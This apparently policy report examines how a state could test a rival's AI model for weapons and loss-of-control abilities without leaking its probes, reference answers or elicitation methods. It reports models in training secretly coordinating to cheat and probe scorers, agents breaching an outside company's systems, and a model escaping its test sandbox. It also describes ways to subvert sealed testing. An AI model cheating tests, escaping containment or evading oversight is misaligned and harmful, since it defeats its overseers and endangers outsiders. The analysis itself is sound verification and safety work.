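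The verifier could announce that it can do this without showing evidence, but the rival may not believe it. Green and Long describe an alternative. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked but fed it false information about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. This method is less suited to agreed tests, because a rival that found false information in a probe would have good reason to reject the verdict.

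A state can also show an ability without lying about it. Holmes (2020), reviewing the 2020 study in *Article Review 145*, gives the example of a navy that demonstrates it can hit ships from a certain distance but keeps its missile's technical data secret. A verifier could do something similar by letting the rival choose a model with a planted weakness, finding the weakness at home and returning only the answer. The rival would learn that the method works but would not see the prompts or tools.

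Holmes adds that a weapon may fail when it is needed if secrecy has kept its crew from ever practising with it. A probe that the verifier has run only on its own country's models could fail for the same reason. But all of these cases concern weapons, and it is a guess that governments would reason the same way about AI tests. A verifier may have to reveal something every time it wants a verdict, so it may not be able to choose the moment as a state revealing a missile can.

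### How quickly the secrets lose their value

Proof that the verifier can solve a hard task reveals less once the rival's own model can solve it. Suppose the model can now handle tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and that this length doubles every four months. It will reach a 40-hour task after 4 × log₂(40/8) months, or a little over nine. By then the verifier's experts may also be able to solve harder tasks, and the old probe will reveal little about their current limit.

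An elicitation prompt that makes up for one model's bad habits may be useless with the next. Scoring software stays useful longer, because the developer can train each new model on it until the task becomes too easy for the model to learn from. A developer's lead may be short if its technique is visible in a model's outputs. NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5, which CyberScoop still described in September as Anthropic's most advanced commercially available model.

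Software flaws probably lose value faster than they used to. Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser in 2026, although only three warranted an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026). The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that a US order in June also provided for a federal clearinghouse for flaws discovered by AI.

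How much secrecy a government loses by including a secret flaw in a probe depends on how likely someone else is to find the flaw anyway. If the chance is 3% a month, the flaw has even odds of staying secret for 23 months. At 10% a month, the figure falls to less than seven. A government that expects someone else to find a flaw soon has less reason to keep it out of a probe, but including it would still give the rival an attack that works until users install the repair.

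Knowledge of a weakness in the rival's model may become worthless as soon as the developer trains a new version, but the person who supplied it remains in as much danger as before. If the developer identifies the engineer who passed on the password, the verifier also loses whatever that engineer would have told it about later models.

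## Hazardous technical content in probes

A probe about weapons may contain information that would help any reader cause harm, whichever government wrote it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the definition covers only true information, it excludes a transcript in which a model confidently describes a method that would never work, though someone could still get hurt trying it.

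Bostrom describes several ways information can be hazardous. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person can work out. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a fact that is already public, which can help a person planning harm choose among many options. A template hazard comes from a way of working that others can copy. The table applies these terms to the honey cake probe.

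| Part of the probe | Main hazard | What a stranger could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | idea, attention | It may be possible to work out the recipe from a slice and three measurements |
| Test environment | data | Whether a guess is right, without baking anything |
| Reference answer | data | The recipe, including the two-day rest |
| Elicitation method | template | How to get the recipe out of another model |
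| Pass mark | attention | How reliable a recipe has to be before the state worries |
| Transcript | data | A full recipe, written for a home baker |

The pass mark would do almost no harm if it leaked beyond the two governments. The task text is usually safer than the answer, but the verifier can make it more hazardous by hiding part of it clumsily. Bostrom points out that an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. For example, a leaked probe with one line blacked out would show readers where to look.

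### Why answers are more hazardous than questions

Suppose the honey cake depends on five choices, such as the oven temperature and the resting time, and each has four plausible options. That makes 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. A baker with only the question would need about 500 attempts on average, and the reference answer reduces that to one. A scoring guide can be even more useful because it also lists which departures from the recipe are acceptable and which mistakes ruin the cake.

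A test environment that marks each choice separately reveals nearly as much as the answer would. The baker has five choices with four options each, and uses the first option for all five, then the second, then the third. Any choice not yet marked correct must need the fourth option, so three attempts reveal the whole recipe. Such shortcuts are more valuable in real weapons work, where a failed attempt may take months, attract the police or injure the person making it.

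A successful transcript can be the most hazardous part of a probe. The verifier's reference answer may need only a few lines because its graders are experts, but the model writes for the user described in the task, so a transcript for a home baker explains steps that an expert would leave out. It may also show where the model went wrong and how it recovered. Transcripts of ten attempts could contain several working methods, including some the verifier hadn't thought of.

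Transcripts are much less useful if nobody has marked them for correctness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that chemistry testers couldn't tell from the model's tone whether it had found a quantity, estimated it or made it up, so they had to work it out again themselves. Once the verifier has marked a transcript correct, the reader can skip this step, which may be the only one that required an expert.

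How dangerous the reference answer is also depends on whether the model passes the probe. If the model passes, anyone with unrestricted access to it can get an answer without the probe. If it fails, the reference answer may contain information the model couldn't have provided, so a leak may do more harm even though the verdict on the model is reassuring.

### Results, test sets, techniques and trained models

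Testing a model for dangerous abilities can help those abilities spread. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists four kinds of hazardous material that such testing produces: results, evaluation datasets, elicitation techniques and trained models.

Probe results can show that a new kind of weapon is feasible, which might lead governments to invest in it. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb in the 1940s, whose most valuable secret, by some accounts, was that it could be built. A criminal can also learn which model to steal or trick, even from a bare verdict of "above the threshold".

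Evaluation datasets are hazardous because anyone who obtains them, not just the rival, could train a model on them. Even a thief who couldn't understand the answers could use them as training data. A few dozen probes may not teach a model much, but a verifier that tests many models over several years would build up a larger collection.

According to Shevlane and colleagues, elicitation techniques need the most caution when finding them took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation. A terrorist group could use such a technique on any similar model it had access to, without understanding why the technique works.

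The verifier's tests may themselves lead to the creation of dangerous models. Testers often need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests to see what a model can do. Anthropic used such a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5 for many of its tests. If the verifier insists on the same for the rival's model, the rival's computers will hold a copy that answers almost anything, and perhaps one with extra training on dangerous subjects. Shevlane and colleagues compare the most inventive work of this kind to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. The two states could agree to delete the copy afterwards, but the verifier would struggle to confirm that no other copy exists.

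### The rival state and everyone else

The rival state receives some of this material as part of the test. It has its own laboratories and weapons scientists, so it may already know the answers. A terrorist group, a criminal gang or a poorer government could later obtain the material through a leak or theft.

In the honey cake example, the rival's state bakery may already know about the two-day rest, in which case sending it the recipe would add little to what it can do. But the verifier wrote the probe because it feared home bakers, and a clerk at the rival's testing institute could sell them the file. Suppose twenty people at the institute can open the file, and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak within five years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The verifier can't vet the twenty people or find out how carefully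 the institute supervises them.

The rival has its own reasons to prevent a leak if the danger also threatens its citizens, as a contagious disease would. It has less reason to guard a file about the verifier's power stations.

A powerful rival may also have better sources than a set of probes. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that experts think determined states could steal the weights of the most advanced models, and may already have done so. Anthropic thinks a determined attempt by a sophisticated state would have a significant chance of reaching the biological abilities of Mythos 5 without the safeguards, though it doesn't believe such states currently prioritize this. A state that had stolen the model could ask it as many questions as it liked, so a few answers from a probe would add little. This doesn't reduce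 the concern about third parties, most of which couldn't carry out such a theft.

### What a state is likely to lack in each area

In **biology**, a large state already has trained staff, equipment and the published literature, so it would learn little from a probe about a well-known pathogen. Anthropic considers scarce human expertise the main barrier to developing new biological and chemical weapons, and says some of the work requires one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The state could therefore learn a lot from a probe whose answer contains a specialist's unpublished judgement about what will work. Third parties lack more basic things, including materials, a laboratory and practice in using one.

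A state with a large chemical industry can probably make the older chemical weapons without help. It would learn more from a probe about a substance missing from the public lists of controlled chemicals, as the Novichok nerve agents once were. Small groups have trouble producing chemical weapons at scale. Anthropic's chemistry testers rated the model's help in a few areas as close to a specialist's, but found that it couldn't solve the scaling problems in the attacks they planned.

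The basic physics of nuclear weapons is decades old, and the main obstacle for a new nuclear state is getting enough enriched uranium or plutonium. A rival with an arsenal, such as China, already has the material and working designs. But China may lack measurements that the United States has, because it has carried out only 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand. China would learn nothing from a question about the general stages of a weapons programme, but a reference answer with accurate figures for an advanced design might help it improve its weapons.

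A major **cyber** power has skilled attackers and mostly lacks specific things, such as an undisclosed software flaw or a map of a particular network. Third parties lack the skill, but they can use an attack program that someone else has written. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes finding a flaw and writing an attack that exploits it as often the hardest part of an operation, and one that can take years for a valuable target. Copying the finished program takes seconds. A leaked cyber probe could therefore help amateurs much more directly than a leaked biology probe, whose readers would still have to do the laboratory work.

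**Loss of human control** is different because the abilities in question belong to the AI system. Shevlane and colleagues list deceiving people, recognising a test and copying itself to other computers among them. No state has a dependable way to find out what a model would do if it had the chance, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has even a theoretical method. A probe that helped with this would mostly make the rival's own models safer, but its text could end up in the training data of later models, which might learn to recognise the test. Shevlane and colleagues also warn that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread could end with the model spreading.

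### What experiments show about uplift

Uplift is the added chance of causing harm that a person or state gains from a model or a piece of information. The largest public laboratory trial of uplift is the 153-person study that CSIS cites. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave half the group internet access alone and the other half internet access plus the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The cells and the virus were harmless.

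The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% with the internet alone. Because so few people finished, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

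Some other results suggest that the models helped a little. About 69% of participants with models succeeded in growing cells, against 55% of those without, and a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups still rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

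The trial provides little evidence about states because its participants were beginners, they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and models have improved since. Hong and colleagues advise against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model couldn't replace most forms of world-class expertise and so fell below the company's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In September, it also placed a newer version, Mythos 5.1, below the threshold, with some uncertainty.

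The strongest evidence for uplift in June came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant disease specialists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

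These numbers are very small, and outside graders can judge a plan on paper without knowing whether it would work. Anthropic admits it couldn't validate the biological designs in experiments. It was also assessing its own product, although it had little commercial reason to find that the product helps attackers.

Both studies test access to a model, so neither measures how much harm a leaked probe could do. A probe may help less than a model because it can't answer follow-up questions or adapt to a user's mistakes. But its reference answer is correct, while models are often wrong. In the laboratory trial, people with models ordered materials for the DNA task sooner than the others but chose the correct ones no more often, because the models made frequent errors. An expert-checked answer sheet might have helped more at that point, though it wouldn't have taught anyone to handle cells.

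Researchers could directly measure how much each part of a probe helps by giving some home bakers only the question, others the reference answer and others a marked transcript, then comparing their cakes with those of bakers who received nothing. They could do the same with a harmless laboratory task. Measuring what a rival state gains would be much harder because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, such a state's full abilities are classified.

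### Proxy tasks and restricted test sets

The verifier can avoid much of the hazard by using a proxy task, a harmless task chosen because success on it indicates success on a dangerous one. It could ask its bakers to invent a ginger cake with a similar hidden step, then test whether the rival's model can reconstruct that step. If the recipe leaks, the state loses the test but gives away no important secret.

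The best-known public example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, published by Li and colleagues. Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity cost more than $200,000 to write. They test knowledge that precedes hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it, rather than asking for the hazardous knowledge directly. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

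WMDP is now of limited use for comparing models. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four openly available models score between 78% and 86% on the biology questions, where guessing would give 25%. The top two are 0.1 percentage points apart, with a margin of error of nearly two points. A high score is also hard to interpret because, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the chemistry questions leave out the most sensitive information and don't test whether a model can combine what it knows in a task with several steps.

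The ginger cake probe is a proxy and provides weaker evidence than the honey cake probe. Suppose the verifier thinks there is an even chance that the rival's model can reconstruct the honey cake. A model with this ability passes either probe 90% of the time. A model without it passes the honey cake probe 5% of the time and the ginger cake probe 40% of the time.

| Result | Belief after the honey cake probe | Belief after the ginger cake probe |
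|---|---|---|
| Pass | 95% | 69% |
| Fail | 10% | 14% |

With these numbers, a failure on the proxy is almost as informative as a failure on the real thing, but a pass is much less so. Li and colleagues similarly think that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to put that knowledge together.

Barnett and Thiergart are more sceptical about failures, because testers may not have drawn out everything a model can do. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt. If poor elicitation made a capable model pass the ginger cake probe only half the time, a failure would leave the verifier's belief at 45%, hardly lower than before the test.

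A proxy can be secret without being hazardous. Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on two tests that use unpublished data. In one, the model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts how other sequences will score and designs better ones. In the other, it predicts which altered shells of a harmless gene-therapy virus will assemble correctly. Because the data are unpublished, models can't have memorised the answers, and a leak should do little harm beyond spoiling the test. But Anthropic says success on each test is "necessary but insufficient" to show the dangerous ability. Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of human participants at predicting the RNA scores, and Anthropic still judged it below its threshold for new weapons. A rival could use the same argument to dispute a verdict based on proxies.

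The alternative is to keep hazardous tests but restrict who may see them. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 biology prompts by risk. It places 249 in a narrow group whose subjects could contribute to a catastrophe, and recommends that models refuse to answer these for all general users. Another 149 concern research with both useful and harmful applications, and would be open to verified scientists. The remaining 144 are safe to answer. Members of the biosecurity community seeking access to the most dangerous subjects would need additional vetting.

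BioTIER measures whether a model refuses, so a tester can score the responses without knowing the right answers. A state could check a rival's safeguards this way without sending reference answers. But it would learn nothing about what the model can do without those safeguards, and the questions could still point to dangerous ideas.

Restricting access to hazardous probes works when a trusted organisation can check who is asking and exclude those it doubts. A verifier that sends such a probe to a rival's computers gives it to a party that would probably fail this check. Unless the testing arrangement hides the probe's text from the rival, the verifier has to choose between a safer proxy and a hazardous probe that provides better evidence.

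### Legal limits on transfer

In the United States, nuclear probes face the tightest restrictions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about designing nuclear weapons or producing material for them as "Restricted Data", whoever writes it, until the government declassifies it. An American official who marked a Chinese model's answer on weapon design as correct might therefore disclose Restricted Data just by confirming it. The Act allows the government to share weapons information chiefly with allies that contribute to common defence, which excludes China. The United States could still use declassified physics or a proxy in its probes.

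Export controls cover a wider range of subjects. The Commerce Department controls technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department controls technical data about weapons. Sending controlled information abroad counts as an export, even as a text file, although most published information is exempt. To comply with these rules, Li and colleagues removed sensitive material from WMDP before releasing it. A company or university that writes probes for the government would have to be equally careful. But the government can issue licences or make exceptions, so export controls might delay an agreed test without preventing it.

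The rules may also apply to the models themselves. The software vendor Bike4Mind says in *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. If this secondhand account is right, the US government was willing to use export controls to restrict a commercial model three days after its system card was published.

The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids them to help any state or group make or acquire biological weapons. The ban applies regardless of whether the recipient has nuclear weapons or how much biology it already knows. The convention also encourages the exchange of information for peaceful purposes, and a verifier could argue that testing a model to prevent an attack is such a purpose. That argument would be reasonable for a proxy task or a general question,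 but weak if the reference answer contained working instructions. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bans assistance with chemical weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, but it bans helping other states make them only if those states are not recognised nuclear powers. China is recognised because it exploded a bomb before 1967. The treaty therefore wouldn't stop the United States from showing China a probe about weapon design, although American secrecy law probably would. If the tested state were India or Pakistan, the ban on assistance would apply in full, because both first tested nuclear weapons after the 1967 cutoff.

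## How the testing arrangement changes what the rival receives

How much of a probe the rival receives depends mainly on whose computers run the model. If the developer has published the model, the verifier can download it and test it on its own computers. Otherwise, the verifier can send questions to the model over the internet, as a paying customer does, or send staff to the rival's data centre. The two states could also load their secrets into a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's owner and can prove which code it ran.

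The table shows who sees each part of the probe if everything works as intended and the verifier announces nothing afterwards. It assumes the verifier marks the answers at home, except in the sealed test.

| Arrangement | Task | Reference answer | Transcript | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | Verifier | Verifier | Verifier | Verifier |
| Rival's network service | Both | Verifier | Both | Verifier |
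| Rival's data centre | Both | Verifier | Both | Verifier |
| Trusted execution environment | Verifier | Verifier | Neither | Both, in the agreed form |

### Testing a downloaded model

A developer can't supervise what others do with a model it has published, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* explains. The verifier can therefore give a downloaded model the honey cake probe without telling the rival about the cake, the test or the result. It doesn't have to negotiate which subjects to test. It can also use its best elicitation method, including extra training, and repeat the test as often as its resources allow.

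Outsiders already test Chinese models without a government agreement. In August 2026 the American firm Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's publicly available Kimi K3 model had escaped a cybersecurity test environment built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*.

The published model may be weaker than the one the developer keeps. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A low score on the published model might show only that the developer reduced these functions effectively. The verifier can test whether extra training restores the ability, which would matter because criminals could do the same, but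 it still won't know what the unreleased version can do.

### China may close its most capable models

So far this arrangement has mostly favoured the United States, because China's leading developers have usually published their models' weights while American companies offer their best models only as a service. MacCarthy (July 2026) wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed.

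On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that passed any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), or a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold, but four, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold.

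The draft goes further for the abilities a verifier would probably most want to test. It would ban exports of AI that is highly successful at producing malicious code, escaping test environments or copying itself, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson cited the risk that malicious groups would use such technology against critical infrastructure and government systems.

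The proposal doesn't amount to a ban on open models. It exempts technology that is already public, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says open-source releases of restricted technology may qualify for automatic authorization. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the outflow but isn't doing so now. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal in early December.

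Some companies are already more cautious about releasing weights. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without them. Transpacifica notes that Alibaba had also withheld its top model earlier in the year, apparently for business reasons, so the government may not be behind the latest decision. Either way, a foreign government can't download the latest model and would have to test it by a method that reveals more about the government's probes.

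### Asking over the network

Many of these models could still be used over a network. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but excludes access through application programming interfaces (APIs). With an API, a customer's software sends text to a model on the developer's computers and gets an answer back.

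The operator can read the question and the answer. Chinese authorities have shown a similar concern about American services. According to MacCarthy, they told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that allow US surveillance of what users do.

A verifier could run the probes covertly through an ordinary customer account. A busy commercial service could easily overlook the 240 transcripts from a set of 24 probes, but two dozen puzzles about one country's secret recipes would stand out if the developer later became suspicious and searched its logs. A Chinese verifier would also have to get around American companies' regional restrictions. MacCarthy says many Chinese researchers already do this through overseas proxies.

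A verifier testing as a customer also gets the model with its safeguards on. If the model refuses to write the recipe, the verifier can't tell whether it lacks the ability or was trained to refuse. The verifier can't see which model is answering either, so a developer that recognised the account could substitute a weaker one.

Repeating a test can help expose such a substitution. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest checking whether the model on the public service performs about as well as the one tested earlier. Suppose the model succeeds at the honey cake in two of ten attempts during the official test, and in eight of ten when the verifier asks through an ordinary account. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the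 twenty attempts, the official test would have had two or fewer only about 1% of the time. With four successes in the official test and six through the ordinary account, the figure is about 33%, so the verifier would need many more attempts to detect a small difference.

### Why the reference answer can stay at home

Because the model needs only the question, the verifier can keep the right answer at home and score the transcripts there. The rival sees a correct recipe only if the model writes one in the transcript, and even then doesn't know that the verifier marked it correct.

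The verifier can also keep much of the test environment to itself. To try a recipe in the simulated kitchen, the model sends it as text. The verifier runs the kitchen and returns the cake's height, moisture and colour. The rival sees the results for the recipes its model tried, perhaps a few hundred, but can't use the kitchen to try thousands more.

This works less well if the elicitation method includes extra training on the rival's computers. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each of many attempts. The verifier could calculate the scores at home and send them over, but then the rival would learn which answers were right. Downloading the model avoids this problem, because the training also takes place on the verifier's computers.

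If the verifier scores the transcripts at home, the tested state also has to take the verifier's word for the result. The verifier could use a cryptographic commitment to show later that it hadn't changed its reference answer after seeing the transcripts, but the tested state might still suspect the verifier of marking a poor answer as a good one.

### Inside the rival's data centre

A test in the rival's data centre gives the verifier better access to the model. The verifier's staff may be able to train the model further or examine its internal workings, which Scher and Thiergart think an effective test could require. The staff may also be able to check that the developer hasn't substituted another model. But the task text, the transcripts and any elicitation method they use pass through machines the rival controls. If the staff bring the scoring software, the rival may be able to copy that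 too.

The tested state also takes a risk by letting inspectors in. Bucknall and colleagues point out that they could learn about the installed hardware, its vulnerabilities and the data centre's security systems. That state will therefore want to inspect whatever the inspectors bring in and take away, much as the Open Skies Treaty allowed observation flights only with approved sensors.

The state could still let the inspectors take transcripts home without much risk to the weights, because a strict limit on outgoing data would block the weights but leave room for the transcripts. At one byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters fills 2,000 gigabytes. If each of the 240 transcripts takes up 50 kilobytes, the whole set comes to 12 megabytes, so the weights are more than 160,000 times as large.

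Scher and Thiergart also consider a mutually trusted data centre, one that both states think is very unlikely to leak. The verifier would still have to make sure the rival had delivered the right model. If the data centre were outside China, the draft rules could create a legal obstacle, because they would treat deploying a restricted model on infrastructure abroad as an export.

### Sealed testing, step by step

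A trusted execution environment could let the two states run a test without showing each other the model or the probes. The procedure might work like this:

1. **Agree on the program.** Both states read the source code of the program that will load the model, give it the probes, mark the answers and print the result. The program contains no probes or weights, so each side can inspect it freely.
2. **Seal the secrets.** The tested state encrypts the model's weights. The verifier encrypts the task texts, the reference answers and the pass marks. Both deliver the encrypted files to the machine and keep the keys that open them.
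3. **Prove which code is running.** The chip calculates a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. It signs the fingerprint with a private key built into the chip. Each state checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. If they match, it sends its decryption key to the protected part of the processor.
4. **Score inside.** The program opens the files and gives the model the honey cake task. It then compares the recipes with the reference answer and counts the successes. The owner of the machine can't read any of this.
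5. **Release the agreed result.** The program prints "above the agreed threshold" or "below the agreed threshold" and erases the rest, including the transcripts.

The verifier also wants to know that the tested model is the one the rival uses. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing fingerprints of the weights and code taken during testing and deployment. This doesn't reveal the weights, but the deployed model would also have to run on hardware that can produce a trustworthy fingerprint. Developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, and even a harmless update would change the fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart suggest that secure records of each change could show whether the released version differs only slightly from the tested one.

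Scoring inside the machine has to be automatic, because no person may read the answers. That is easy when the simulated kitchen can measure the cake. For a long written plan, another AI model might have to do the grading, and both states would have to trust it. Neither could check the transcript for grading mistakes, because the program would have erased it.

The two states could instead have the program encrypt the transcripts so that only the verifier can read them. The verifier would score them at home, so the reference answer would never enter the machine. The tested state would have to let the verifier see some of its model's answers and accept a score it couldn't check.

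### What a sealed test still gives away

The two states still have to agree on what the test may cover, so the negotiations reveal as much as before. The program's source code can reveal more. If it includes a simulated kitchen, the rival knows that some probes are about baking. The verifier could load the kitchen as one of its sealed files, but then the rival would have to run software it hadn't read beside its model. It might accept this if the agreed program could release only a yes-or-no result.

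The owner of the machine can also measure how long the test runs and how much power it uses. According to Scher and Thiergart, researchers have had some success identifying what chips are doing from such measurements. The program could run for a fixed time regardless of the number of probes, though this would waste some computing.

Even a one-word verdict can help a rival that cheats. Suppose the sealed test covers only one of the four secret recipes, and the rival doesn't know which. It submits a model rigged to succeed at cake and cheese and fail at jam and pickle. If the verdict is "above", the recipe must be cake or cheese, and a second rigged model can show which. Four verdicts could identify one recipe out of sixteen. Comparing the tested model's fingerprint with the deployed model's makes this harder, because the rival would have to offer its customers the rigged version.

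A test can also reveal information when the model uses tools that connect to outside services. If the model looks up flour in an online database of food chemistry, the machine's owner can see when and where the request is sent, even without being able to read it. The database's operator may see the question. The verifier can avoid this by putting a copy of the database inside the sealed machine, but it can't copy the whole internet. A model that depends on live websites may therefore do worse in the sealed test than for a real user.

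### Whether the hardware is secure enough

Scher and Thiergart describe secure testing as "nearly solved in theory" for basic evaluations, but doubt that existing hardware would be secure enough for testing between states. Writing in November 2024, they assumed a well-resourced government would try to break the system. Nvidia hadn't designed the protection on its chips to withstand advanced physical attacks, and the chips hadn't had enough real-world testing to justify much confidence.

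The protection on Nvidia's H100 chip also worked only when a test used a single chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model that fills 2,000 gigabytes needs at least 25 of them. Newer hardware may have removed this limit, but more chips also mean more connections to protect. Scher and Thiergart thought it could be feasible within one to four years to prove that the same model ran in two places. They expected that reliable tests might take several years if existing chips turned out to have flaws that nobody could repair.

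In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also see severe security challenges for checks that rely on features built into AI chips. One is that a side may not trust the chip's supplier. China would have to believe that nobody in the United States had kept a copy of an American chip's private key, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Baker and colleagues recommend developing open designs that experts can examine thoroughly, and small computing clusters that both sides can physically guard. They expect the technical checks they studied to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress.

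Someone who extracted a chip's private key could sign the fingerprint of the agreed program while running a different one. The verifier would see the right fingerprint and send its decryption key, which would give the rival every probe along with the reference answers. This is more than the rival would get through an ordinary API, and the verifier might never find out. Until the hardware is more trustworthy, the verifier has good reason not to send its reference answers, even when it sends the task texts sealed.

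### When a cyber test reaches outsiders

A cyber probe can also harm people outside the test. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents compromised the live business systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. CSIS reports that Hugging Face later used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events from the intrusion.

There had been warning signs. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI accidentally gave models in training some impossible tasks several weeks earlier. The models began using shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat, although nobody had told them to carry out cyber operations. OpenAI discovered this after an outage, fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days, the models had recreated their communication channel.

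CSIS says the agents were looking for test solutions, but METR, which investigated their behaviour, concluded in August 2026 that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. Either aim is a problem for a verifier that keeps its scoring software on a network the model can reach. Scoring at home on a separate system therefore protects the reference answer from both the model and the rival. In a sealed test, the program could be set to load the reference answer only after the model had finished.

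*Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (Moon, 2026) reports that the escape gave Kimi K3 access to the internet. Ding and Anderson note that the model didn't try to breach other companies' websites. But the case shows that a verifier who downloads a model also becomes responsible for containing it.

Responsibility would be harder to assign if an American cyber probe caused a Chinese model to attack a hospital from a data centre in China. The hospital's government might blame China, while Beijing blamed the American probe. The two states would need to agree beforehand who could stop the test and who would warn the victim. They could reduce the risk by cutting off all outside connections, but they would then learn less about what the model could do with internet access. CSIS argues that, after the recent containment failures, tests shouldn't perfectly reproduce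 real conditions such as classified networks and military systems.

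## Disclosing probes after the test

After a test, the verifier has to decide how much of its evidence to show. If the rival's government calls the honey cake test rigged, the verifier could settle the argument by publishing the whole probe, but that would also give everyone the recipe.

### Why disclose anything

If the tested state receives only the verdict, it can't tell whether the test was fair. The prompt may have given away part of the answer, or the graders may have passed answers that wouldn't work. With the task, the reference answer and the transcripts, its experts can look for such faults and rerun the test themselves.

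They need the transcripts because a score alone may not show how the model earned it. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, warns in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made along the way. In a probe, the mistake could be the tester's. If the tester left the recipe in a file in the simulated kitchen, the model could score ten out of ten without knowing anything about cakes.

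Other governments have less interest in the details, but the verifier may ask them to ban the model or join in sanctions. Because the verifier is accusing a competitor, they have reason to want evidence beyond its own claim.

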